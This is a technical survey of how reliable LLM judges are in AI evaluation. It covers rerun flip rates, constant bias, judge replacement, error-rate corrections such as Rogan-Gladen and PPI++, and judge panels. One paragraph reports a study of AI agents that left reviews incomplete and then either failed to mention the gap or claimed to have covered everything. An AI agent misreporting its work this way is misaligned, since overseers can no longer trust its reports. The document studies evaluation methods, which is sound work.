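*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, June 2026) reports an experiment in which two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each gave 50 verdicts on each of 29 pairs of answers at the default temperature of 1. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that differed from the judge's majority verdict on the pair, averaged 13.6%. A minority of pairs accounted for most of the flips. The median flip rate was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, but each judge had eight pairs with a rate above 20%.

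A single verdict matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs in 86.6% of cases. The majority of three runs matched it in about 90%, and reaching 95% took 11 runs on average. Three runs were enough to reach 95% for the 14 pairs with low flip rates, but even 50 runs were not enough for the other 15.

If a judge picks answer X in 90% of runs, a majority vote over three runs picks X 97% of the time. If it picks X in only 60% of runs, the evaluator needs about 65 runs for the majority to pick X with 95% probability. Even then, the result would show only that the judge picks X slightly more often than the other answer, and X could still be the worse answer.

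The study is a poor guide to current judges because it tested only two small, older models from one company. The pairs were also hard to judge, since the judges rated both sets of answers above 9 out of 10 on average. Yagubyan randomized the order of the answers between runs, so the 13.6% may reflect position bias as well as noise. At temperature zero, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. One pair still had a flip rate of 50% with GPT-4.1-mini, the same rate a judge would produce by always picking the first answer when the order is random.

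A more recent judge was much more consistent on a different task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge 774 cases in which an AI agent had left a review incomplete, classifying whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it or claimed to have covered everything. When run eight times on the same prompt, the judge gave the same verdict every time in 91.1% of cases. A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time, which is a repeat flip rate of 2.3% by Yagubyan's measure.

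### Four judges, ten reruns

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, September 2026) reports a much larger test. Four judges at temperature zero evaluated the same answers from ten candidates ten times. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, they compared each answer with a fixed baseline answer, which gave 5,000 and 8,050 comparisons respectively. On MT-Bench, they scored each answer on its own.

The table shows how often two runs of the same judge disagreed. For MT-Bench, two runs disagreed if they scored different candidates higher, or if only one of them gave a tie. Counting disagreements between pairs of runs can give up to twice the figure that Yagubyan's measure gives for the same verdicts.

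| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn | Average MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 7.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | 9.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% | 7.64 |

The flips were concentrated in a small share of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the study's main judge, changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons. On those comparisons, 39.6% of pairs of runs disagreed, and multiplying the two figures gives the overall disagreement rate of 4.9%. Across all judges, the disagreement rate on such comparisons was between 34% and 40%, so the judges differed mainly in how many comparisons they changed their verdicts on.

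Ayyagari interprets these comparisons as cases where the two answers were close in quality. The study has no independent measure of quality to confirm this, but a smaller pilot supports it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared two related models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, the verdicts differed in about 2.9% of run pairs, more than twenty times the judge's rate in the main Arena-Hard test. The pilot also used a different verdict format, which may explain part of the gap.

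Haiku was less repeatable than Sonnet 4.6 in Norman and colleagues' test on MT-Bench pairs, so its near-perfect repeatability elsewhere is not a fixed property of the model. Ayyagari also did not prevent caching, in which a provider returns a stored answer instead of running the model again. The true flip rates in that study may therefore be higher, and the differences between judges may be less reliable than they look.

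Most of the noise disappeared when Ayyagari averaged over hundreds of prompts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the same candidates made up the top one, top three and top five in every rerun on both pairwise benchmarks. The noisier judges also ranked the same candidate first every time, but their lower rankings varied. On Arena-Hard, the top three differed in 51% to 62% of pairs of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, depending on how ties were broken, and the top five differed in 53% with Sonnet 4.6.

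Even Haiku's top five differed in at least 36% of pairs of runs, because two candidates were almost tied for fifth place. Whether a ranking stays the same when the judge is run again depends on the gaps between candidates as well as the judge's noise.

### Judge noise and the choice of prompts

A benchmark contains only some of the prompts its designers could have chosen, and a different selection would give different win rates. Rerunning the judge does not reduce this uncertainty.

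Suppose a candidate wins 60% of comparisons, with no ties. The variance of a single verdict is then 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the judge picks the candidate with probability p on a given prompt, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the variance from rerunning is half that, p(1 − p). Gemini 2.5 Pro has a repeat flip rate of 4.94%, so rerunning accounts for only about 0.025 of the 0.24.

- With one run, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.24 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points.
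- With endless reruns, it is √(0.215 / 500), or 2.1 points.
- With one run on 1,000 prompts, it is √(0.24 / 1,000), or 1.5 points.

On a fixed set of 500 prompts, judge noise alone has a standard error of 0.7 points, enough to change the order of candidates that are almost tied. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% on AlpacaEval 2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judge, reversed their order in four of ten runs.

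Ayyagari separated judge noise from the uncertainty due to the choice of prompts by resampling the data 20,000 times. Each sample used a new selection of prompts and one of the ten verdicts for each prompt. Two neighbours in the ranking counted as unresolved if the higher one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the samples. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard were unresolved, and all six would have been unresolved even without judge noise. Across all judges and both pairwise benchmarks, judge noise added at most one unresolved pair to those already unresolved because of the choice of prompts. The exact counts depend on how similar these ten candidates were, and a noisier judge would add more.

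### What averaging leaves behind

Averaging repeated verdicts reduces noise but has no effect on a constant bias. If a judge's scores have a bias b and a standard deviation σ between runs, the typical error of an average over R runs is

√(b² + σ²/R).

In Yagubyan's study, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a 10-point scale. The next table adds an invented bias of half a point.

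| Runs averaged | Typical error without bias | Typical error with a bias of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 11 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

The first few runs help in both cases. After 11 runs the biased judge has almost reached its limit of 0.5, and its averages agree so closely that they could be mistaken for accurate ones.

Majority voting can make a judge wrong more often. If padding causes a judge to pick the wrong answer in 70% of runs on some pair, a majority of 11 runs will be wrong 92% of the time. Rerunning a judge therefore cannot correct a consistent bias, such as favouring one position.

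*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested repeated votes on LLMBar at a temperature of 0.7, so that a judge's votes could vary. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. It made nearly the same errors each time. The correlation between the errors of repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 across the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges, where 1 means that the votes on a pair were always all right or all wrong. Repeated votes from one model therefore do little to correct wrong verdicts, though votes from different models may be less correlated.

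### Replacing the judge changes more

Ayyagari's data let us directly compare rerunning a judge with replacing it. Kendall's τ measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and about 45 × (1 − τ)/2 of those pairs are in opposite order in the two rankings. The table gives the results for Arena-Hard.

| Comparison | Kendall's τ | Candidate pairs in opposite order |
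|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, two runs | 0.96 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, two runs | 0.92 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, two runs | 0.90 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 13 |

Replacing the judge changed the ranking more than rerunning it did, even when the new judge was the next version of the same model. The judges agreed better on AlpacaEval 2 than on Arena-Hard, with τ between different judges of 0.87 to 0.96 on AlpacaEval 2. Part of the disagreement on Arena-Hard may come from a length limit that cut off about 13% of the answers there, since judges may treat unfinished answers differently.

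Ayyagari also listed 15 pairs of candidates in which one seemed likely to rank higher, mostly because of its developer's product tiers or its place on public leaderboards. Twelve of the expected orderings held in all ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held in every run of every judge.

One of the four lost orderings, Claude Opus 4.5 above Claude Haiku 4.5, was lost to noise, because only a single run of Sonnet 4.5 did not reproduce it. For each of the other three, at least one judge reversed the order in most of its runs. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge that ranked itself above Qwen3-235B, which may be self-preference or another effect of the unfinished answers. If an ordering only has to hold in most runs of each judge, 10 of the 15 do.

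The orderings are expectations, not known facts, so a failure doesn't show which judge was wrong. All the judges with AlpacaEval 2 results ranked Qwen3-Next-80B above the larger Qwen3-235B, and the expectation may have been wrong in that case.

### A newer judge is a different judge

Teams often replace a judge because a newer or larger model has come out. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, from July 2026, tested two series of such replacements on four sets of human judgments. The first series was four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the second was four MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7.

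Among the Qwen3 models, only the first step in size, from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, brought a statistically robust gain. It raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%, and accuracy on votes from Chatbot Arena also rose. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, accuracy on LLMBar rose to 67.8%, but accuracy on PandaLM, another set of human preferences, fell from 77.9% to 76.9%. No step between neighbouring MiniMax releases changed accuracy on the pairwise datasets by more than 2.2 percentage points.

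When the order of the two answers was swapped, Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict on 32.0% of LLMBar pairs, and the MiniMax judges changed theirs on 11.7% to 14.7%. The newest MiniMax judge, M2.7, had the 14.7% rate. Across all eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to change their verdicts less often (a correlation of −0.96), but this is weak evidence of a general rule because it covers only two model lines and one dataset.

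Two judges that are each right on 86% of pairs can disagree on up to 28% of them if they make mistakes on different pairs. Zhang and Yang had GPT-5.4 and its successor, GPT-5.5, score 220 research proposals. Between two runs of GPT-5.5, 18.2% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, compared with 27.3% between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Two thirds of the turnover between the models might therefore have occurred without any upgrade.

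Verdicts based on a fixed pass mark were more sensitive to the replacement. GPT-5.5 was stricter, and at a pass mark of 6 out of 10 the two versions gave different verdicts on 32.7% of proposals. Converting GPT-5.4's scores to GPT-5.5's scale cut this to 19.1%. The conversion didn't change the order of the proposals, so the differences in ranking remained.

Newer judges are not always stricter. Qwen 3.6 gave higher scores than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, but its written explanations still discussed each proposal specifically, so a person reading a few of them might not have noticed the fault. A rerun wouldn't have exposed it either. Only 2.7% of Mistral's top 30% changed between runs, because a fixed rule broke the many ties the same way each time.

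### Detecting a replacement

A provider can change a hosted judge without notice, and a fall in scores may then look like a fall in the quality of the candidate. To tell a changed judge from a worse candidate, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) has the judge rescore, at regular intervals, answers from a fixed set that people have already scored. Changes in the candidate cannot affect these answers, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones points to a change in the judge.

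This check needs a statistical test that stays valid when a team monitors the results continuously. An ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams where nothing had changed. Li's test allows for repeated looks and detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 trials.

Before upgrading a judge, a team can run the old and new versions several times on the same small set. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 calls. A small set may show that the judge has changed but give a poor estimate of the size of the change. On 48 test proposals, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on 12.5% of pass/fail decisions, compared with 32.7% on the larger set.

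## How judge errors change a comparison between two systems

A judge's errors matter most when they change which of two candidates looks better. That depends more on whether the judge errs equally often for both candidates than on how many errors it makes.

### Equal error rates shrink the gap

Take a judge that passes or fails each answer. Let θ be a candidate's true pass rate, the share of its answers that are good by some standard outside the judge, such as human verdicts. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good answers that it passes, and its true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad answers that it fails. It therefore passes bad answers at a rate of 1 − TNR, and the observed pass rate is

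p = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × (1 − TNR).

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

p = (1 − TNR) + J × θ, with J = TPR + TNR − 1.

Statisticians call J Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often. If the judge has the same TPR and TNR for candidates X and Y, the constant cancels in the subtraction:

p_X − p_Y = J × (θ_X − θ_Y).

A true gap of Δ therefore appears as JΔ, and the better candidate still scores higher on average as long as J is positive. With a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 80%, J is 0.7. If X's true pass rate is 80% and Y's is 76%, the judge passes 76.0% of X's answers and 73.2% of Y's, so X's 4-point lead shrinks to 2.8 points in the judge's scores.

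The pass rates are also wrong. This judge understates both candidates' pass rates, but it would overstate a true pass rate of 30% as 41%. Such errors matter when a release depends on a fixed pass mark, and much less when a team only wants to pick the better of two systems. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) therefore recommends reporting separately whether a judge gets the order right and whether it gets the level right. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, the lenient judges scored AI-written solutions 6 to 18 raw points above the average of the human reviewers. This offset cancels when two AI candidates receive it equally, but it would mislead anyone who compared the candidates' scores with a human pass mark.

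The same algebra applies to pairwise judging if θ is the share of comparisons that X deserves to win. The earlier formula for random answer order, (1 − r)w + r/2, is the special case where TPR and TNR both equal 1 − r/2, which gives J = 1 − r.

### An advantage for one candidate

Now suppose that the judge passes X's answers more often than their quality warrants, by an amount d for good and bad answers alike. The observed gap becomes

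p_X − p_Y = JΔ + d.

If the judge favours the weaker system by d = 5 points and J is 0.7, a true lead of 4 points is measured as 0.7 × 4 − 5 = −2.2 points, so the weaker system appears to be ahead. A true lead of 15 points is measured as 0.7 × 15 − 5 = 5.5 points, so the stronger system stays ahead. The order reverses whenever the true lead is smaller than d/J, which is 7.1 points here. A 5-point advantage is plausible, since the average family lift in *Who Judges Matters* was 6.7 points of win rate.

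Sampling error adds to this. The table assumes that the stronger system has a true pass rate of 80% and that all verdicts are independent.

| True lead | Favour to the weaker system | Expected observed lead | Standard error, 500 prompts | Stronger system ahead, 500 prompts | Stronger system ahead, 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | none | +2.8 | 2.8 | 85% | over 99% |
| 4 points | 5 points | −2.2 | 2.7 | 20% | under 1% |
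| 15 points | none | +10.5 | 2.9 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 15 points | 5 points | +5.5 | 2.8 | 98% | over 99% |

Adding prompts helps when the judge has the same error rates for both candidates. If the judge favours the weaker of two close candidates, adding prompts makes the wrong result more certain. Using the same prompts for both candidates reduces the standard error, because easy and hard prompts then affect both, but it leaves d unchanged. Stable results on rerun, like the unchanging first place in Ayyagari's tests, do not rule out that the judge favours the weaker candidate.

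*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows how much ignoring such a bias can hurt a search for the best candidates with a Llama judge and a fixed budget of comparisons. Choosing more informative comparisons without correcting for bias raised the share of the truly best candidates found from 50% to 51%. Correcting for bias alone raised it from 50% to 61%, and doing both raised it to 82%.

A judge may also favour a candidate's bad answers more than its good ones. In general,

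d = θ_X × (difference in TPR) + (1 − θ_X) × (difference in false passes),

where each difference is the judge's rate for X minus its rate for Y, and J in the formula for the gap is the judge's J for Y. Suppose the judge passes 20 percentage points more of X's bad answers than of Y's but treats their good answers alike. If X's true pass rate is 76%, its advantage is 4.8 points. If it is 95%, the advantage is only 1 point, because X has few bad answers to benefit from. Self-preference that shows up mainly in failed answers, as in the code tests by Pombal and colleagues, therefore distorts comparisons less when the favoured candidate is strong.

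### How often judges are right

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured TPR and TNR on a task with many possible good answers. Fourteen LLMs wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each LLM judged the feedback from all fourteen. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and the labels for five of those six took about 200 hours.

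Most of the judges passed over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge exactly at these limits has a J of 0.21. Experts found 95.4% of Claude Opus 3's feedback valid and 86.5% of GPT-4's, a gap of 8.9 points. With this judge, the measured rates would be 95.0% and 93.2%, a gap of less than 2 points.

The typical judge's overall accuracy would hide the problem, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. The judge would be right 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that passed everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception among the fourteen judges, with the highest TNR (53.5%) and the lowest TPR (83.8%). Its J of 0.37 is higher than the typical judge's but still low.

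These judges date from 2023 to 2025. Judges in later studies reject far more bad answers, but the tasks are different, so these studies do not show how much of the improvement comes from newer models. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gave its judge the official answers to legal questions and compared the judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with human verdicts. The judge tended to be too strict, often failing answers that were correct but not specific enough. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. The judges Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B read the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

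| Judge and task | TPR | TNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge, feedback on student programs | over 96% | under 25% | about 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, feedback on student programs | 84% | 54% | 0.37 |
| Judge with official answers, legal questions | 85% | 97% | 0.82 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Qwen's maths | 92% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Qwen's engineering | 51% | 92% | 0.43 |
| Mistral Large, Gemma 3's law | 86% | 28% | 0.14 |

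Gemma 4 31B was fairly lenient in maths and very strict in engineering, so a judge's leniency can vary by subject. Part of the strictness may come from Fiedler's setup, which counts a judge as wrong when it rejects poor reasoning that happened to end in the correct answer. Judges also differ widely on a single task, with Norman and colleagues' kappas on JudgeBench ranging from 0.27 to 0.88.

A judge's error rates depend on its prompt. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had judges decide whether AI agents had followed a written safety policy, then reworded the policy. Three annotators confirmed that the rewording didn't change its meaning. In four small judges, rewording flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the flips that occurred when the same prompt was repeated. Moving the exceptions to the start of the policy was the most disruptive change for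 three of the four. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no excess flips. A TPR measured with one rubric may therefore be wrong after someone rewords the rubric, at least for a small judge.

Even a good judge gives many false warnings when real faults are rare. The strongest judges in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) separated faulty from sound cases well, with a discrimination score of 0.81. If 1% of cases contained a fault, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be real, compared with 63% if 5% did. These figures imply that the judge is about 33 times as likely to flag a faulty case as a sound one, but at a prevalence of 1% there are 99 sound cases for every faulty one.

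### Tasks that the judge cannot solve

A judge that can't solve a question has to grade answers by how plausible they look, and wrong answers can look as plausible as right ones. Wrong answers also tend to cluster on hard questions, so the judge's own test score understates the problem.

Suppose a judge can solve 80 of 100 questions and catches every error on those, but passes every answer on the other 20. Candidate Y answers 95% of the 80 questions correctly and half of the other 20, so it makes 4 errors on the first group and 10 on the second. The judge catches only the 4, so its TNR is 29% even though it can solve 80% of the questions. Candidate X does equally well on the 80 questions but answers 80% of the other 20 correctly. X's true pass rate is 92% and Y's is 86%, but the judge passes 96% of both because they differ only on the 20 questions where it passes every answer.

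Experiments support this explanation. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that judges were much better at identifying wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. When judges first wrote their own answer and used it as a reference, their accuracy depended even more on what they knew, and a judge that was confidently wrong penalized correct answers. This method helps most when the judge is already good at the task. For example, GPT-4 was good at the maths problems in the study by Zheng and colleagues, and it made fewer judging errors when it solved them first.

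A correct reference answer gives the judge information it lacks, but it does not prevent every error. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without a reference tend to accept too many wrong answers, while judges that rely only on references mark down correct answers that the references omit. Judges may also ignore the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and adapted the candidates' answers to match. Many judges then graded much less reliably because they relied on their own knowledge instead of the reference. This matters in practice when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date.

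If a judge uses its own answers as the answer key, it can even reverse a ranking. For example, a judge might answer 84% of a set of true/false questions correctly, and two candidates, X and Y, might be right wherever the judge is. If X is right on 95% of the questions and Y on 90%, Y gets the higher score. Y agrees with the judge on the 84% and on the 10% where both are wrong, so it scores 94%, while X scores 84% + 5% = 89%. Each further percentage point of accuracy lowers a candidate's score by one point, and a perfect candidate would score 84%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens on two-choice questions when the candidates are right wherever the judge is. The effect is weaker with real models, but using Llama 3 70B's answers as the key still put the ten best models badly out of order, although it was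 right on 79% of questions in the MMLU benchmark.

A judge that agrees with the truth on 85% of answers can overstate one candidate's score by up to 15 points and understate another's by as much. Without knowing more about its errors, an evaluator can therefore be sure which candidate is better only if their scores differ by more than 30 points. This is the worst case, and in practice many errors affect both candidates alike.

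Unfamiliar outputs can cause similar problems on tasks that look easy. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (ICML 2026) compared safety judges' verdicts with 6,642 human-verified labels. Earlier studies had reported high agreement between judges and people, but the judges in this study often performed near chance on kinds of output that differed from those used to validate them.

### Correcting a pass rate with human labels

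If evaluators know the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true pass rate:

θ = (p + TNR − 1) / J.

With p = 76%, a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 80%, this gives (0.76 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 80%. Rogan and Gladen introduced the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges in four steps:

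1. People label a calibration set, in which m₁ answers turn out to be good and m₀ bad.
2. The judge grades the same answers, which gives estimates of TPR and TNR.
3. The judge grades n new answers, which gives p.
4. The evaluator calculates θ and a standard error that includes the uncertainty in all three estimates.

The squared standard error is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J².

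The first term in the formula comes from the limited number of new answers, and the other two come from the limited number of human labels. Dividing by J² makes the result very imprecise for a weak judge. At J = 0.2, the standard error is five times the square root of the terms in brackets. Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval slightly for small samples. In their simulations with a TPR of 90%, a TNR of 70%, 1,000 new answers and 200 labels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few values of θ.

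Since the correction needs human labels anyway, a team could use them to estimate the pass rate directly. A third method, PPI++ (a form of prediction-powered inference), combines both sources:

θ = h + λ × (p_new − p_labelled).

Here h is the share of labelled answers that people passed, p_new is the judge's pass rate on new answers, and p_labelled is its pass rate on labelled answers. If the judge passes a larger share of the new answers, the labelled sample was probably worse than usual, so the estimate rises. The weight λ minimizes the estimate's standard error. If the judge is useless, λ falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

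The next table gives standard errors in points for the same judge, a true pass rate of 80% and 200 human labels on randomly chosen answers.

| Method | 500 new judge verdicts | Unlimited judge verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Inverted formula | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| PPI++ | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The raw pass rate from 500 verdicts has a standard error of only 1.9 points, but its expected value is 4 points too low. In this example, the inverted formula removes that bias, but the resulting estimate is more uncertain than one based on the human labels alone.

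Lee and colleagues work out when the inverted formula is more precise than human labels alone. With unlimited judge verdicts and equal TPR and TNR, both rates must exceed about 85%. At 90%, the formula improves on human labels only for true pass rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval.

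The inverted formula lets evaluators reuse labels for new candidates, whereas PPI++ needs labelled answers from each one. Reuse is possible because TPR and TNR don't depend on the share of good answers, so a calibration set with many bad answers can still correct the score of a candidate that produces few. Jain and colleagues also reused labels, estimating each judge's TPR and TNR from models whose feedback experts had already checked. With five such models for calibration, their method estimated pass rates to within 1.2 points, while the worst single judge had been off by 17.6 points. Both their method and the inverted formula assume that a judge's error rates are similar for new and old candidates.

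### Why two candidates need separate calibration

If evaluators use one TPR and one TNR to correct both candidates, the estimated gap is the raw gap divided by J. Dividing by a positive J can't change which candidate is ahead. For example, in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), which used GPT-5 as the judge, a calibration that preserved the order of the scores raised the share of correctly directed comparisons only from 66.3% to 66.5%.

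When the judge favours one candidate, applying the same correction to both systems gives Δ + d/J, which enlarges the error from d to d/J. In the earlier example, 5 points of favour turned a true lead of 4 points into a measured difference of −2.2. Dividing by J = 0.7 changes this to −3.1, which looks more rigorous but is further from the truth.

Fiedler found this problem in real data. The table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points. The shared calibration used only labels on Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were an existing system and Gemma a new one.

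| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw verdicts | Inverted formula, shared calibration | Inverted formula, separate calibration | PPI++, separate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |

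In biology, the raw verdicts and the shared calibration both wrongly put Qwen ahead of Gemma, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. With the measured error rates, the formula for d gives Gemma a disadvantage of about 17 points, and its true lead offsets only about 2 of them. The expected gap is therefore −16, roughly the −12.7 in the raw verdicts. Dividing −12.7 by Qwen's J of 0.38 gives the corrected figure of −33.

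Separate calibration removed the confident error but did not give a useful estimate. With Mistral Large, its interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which system was better. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared calibration and correctly identified the better system, but it overstated that system's lead about threefold, and with Mistral Large its interval excluded the true value.

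Fiedler recommends reporting J for each candidate and the difference between them, ΔJ. In biology, the evaluator could have seen from either that sharing one calibration was risky. In maths, the intervals for ΔJ included zero, but the shared calibration still gave Qwen a statistically significant lead when the candidates were really tied. A small ΔJ therefore doesn't prove that two candidates can safely share a calibration. J can also be equal for both candidates when one has a higher TPR and a lower TNR, as happens when a judge adds the same bonus to every answer from that candidate.

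A raw gap can also be right by luck. In law, Mistral Large put Gemma 2.5 points ahead of Qwen, and the true gap was 2.6. But it passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when only 33% and 31% were correct.

Separate calibration also has a drawback, as Lee and colleagues found when they ranked six models by their win rates on Chatbot Arena. They estimated the judge's error rates separately for each model's comparisons, so the correction could change the order. The table shows how often the estimated ranking exactly matched the human one in 100 random splits of the data.

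| Judge | Share of data with human labels | Raw verdicts | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1 usually ranked the models correctly without correction, so correcting its scores with few labels mostly added noise. The correction became worthwhile with more labels. The smallest gap between neighbouring models was about 6 points, while the corrected 95% intervals with GPT-4.1-mini as judge extended 9 to 13 points on either side of the estimate.

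If evaluators know only roughly how accurate a judge is, they can build limits on its error rates into the estimate, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does. But the limits have to hold for both systems.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what a judge can contribute. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones for the candidate under evaluation. With unlimited judge verdicts, the best unbiased method makes each human label worth

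1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. If the judge is no more accurate than the candidate, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best double the value of the labels. In other words, it can save at most half of them, however many verdicts it gives. In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, it saved more than half only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

For the judge with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 80%, ρ² is 0.43 when the true pass rate is 80%, so 200 human labels combined with the judge's scores give about the same precision as 350 human labels alone. Without a judge, a team would need about 820 human labels per candidate for a true lead of 80% over 76% to just reach statistical significance. With this judge and PPI++, it would need about 460.

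The limit applies when the labelled answers come from the candidate under evaluation. A team can avoid it by reusing error rates from earlier candidates instead of labelling new answers, but only if the judge's error rates are the same for the new candidate. Checking that requires human labels on some of the new candidate's answers, and the check matters most when the new candidate is better than the judge or belongs to the same model family.

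## What a panel of judges adds

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators often try to reduce errors by adding judges instead. A panel combines the verdicts of several different judge models, usually by majority vote or by averaging their scores.

### The case for voting

Suppose three judges each grade 80% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three judges are right or exactly two of them are:

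0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, or 89.6%.

Five such judges would reach 94.2% and nine would reach 98.0%. The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect for human juries in 1785.

The gain depends on the judges making different mistakes. If three judges all misgrade the same 20 of 100 answers, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than a single judge. Voting can even lower accuracy to 70%, if each judge still makes 20 errors but the 60 errors fall on 30 answers, with two judges wrong on each.

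Voting also works best when the judges are about equally accurate. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two are right 70% of the time, the majority is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the best judge alone, even if their errors are independent.

### Three small models against GPT-4

Pat Verga and colleagues at the AI company Cohere proposed panels of small models in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They compared GPT-4 with a panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 on question answering and Arena-Hard. The table shows agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) on whether an answer contained the correct information, for three sets of questions.

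| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets, but it hardly differed from its best member, which scored higher on HotpotQA. GPT-4 was also a weak baseline in this comparison, partly because of the prompt. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

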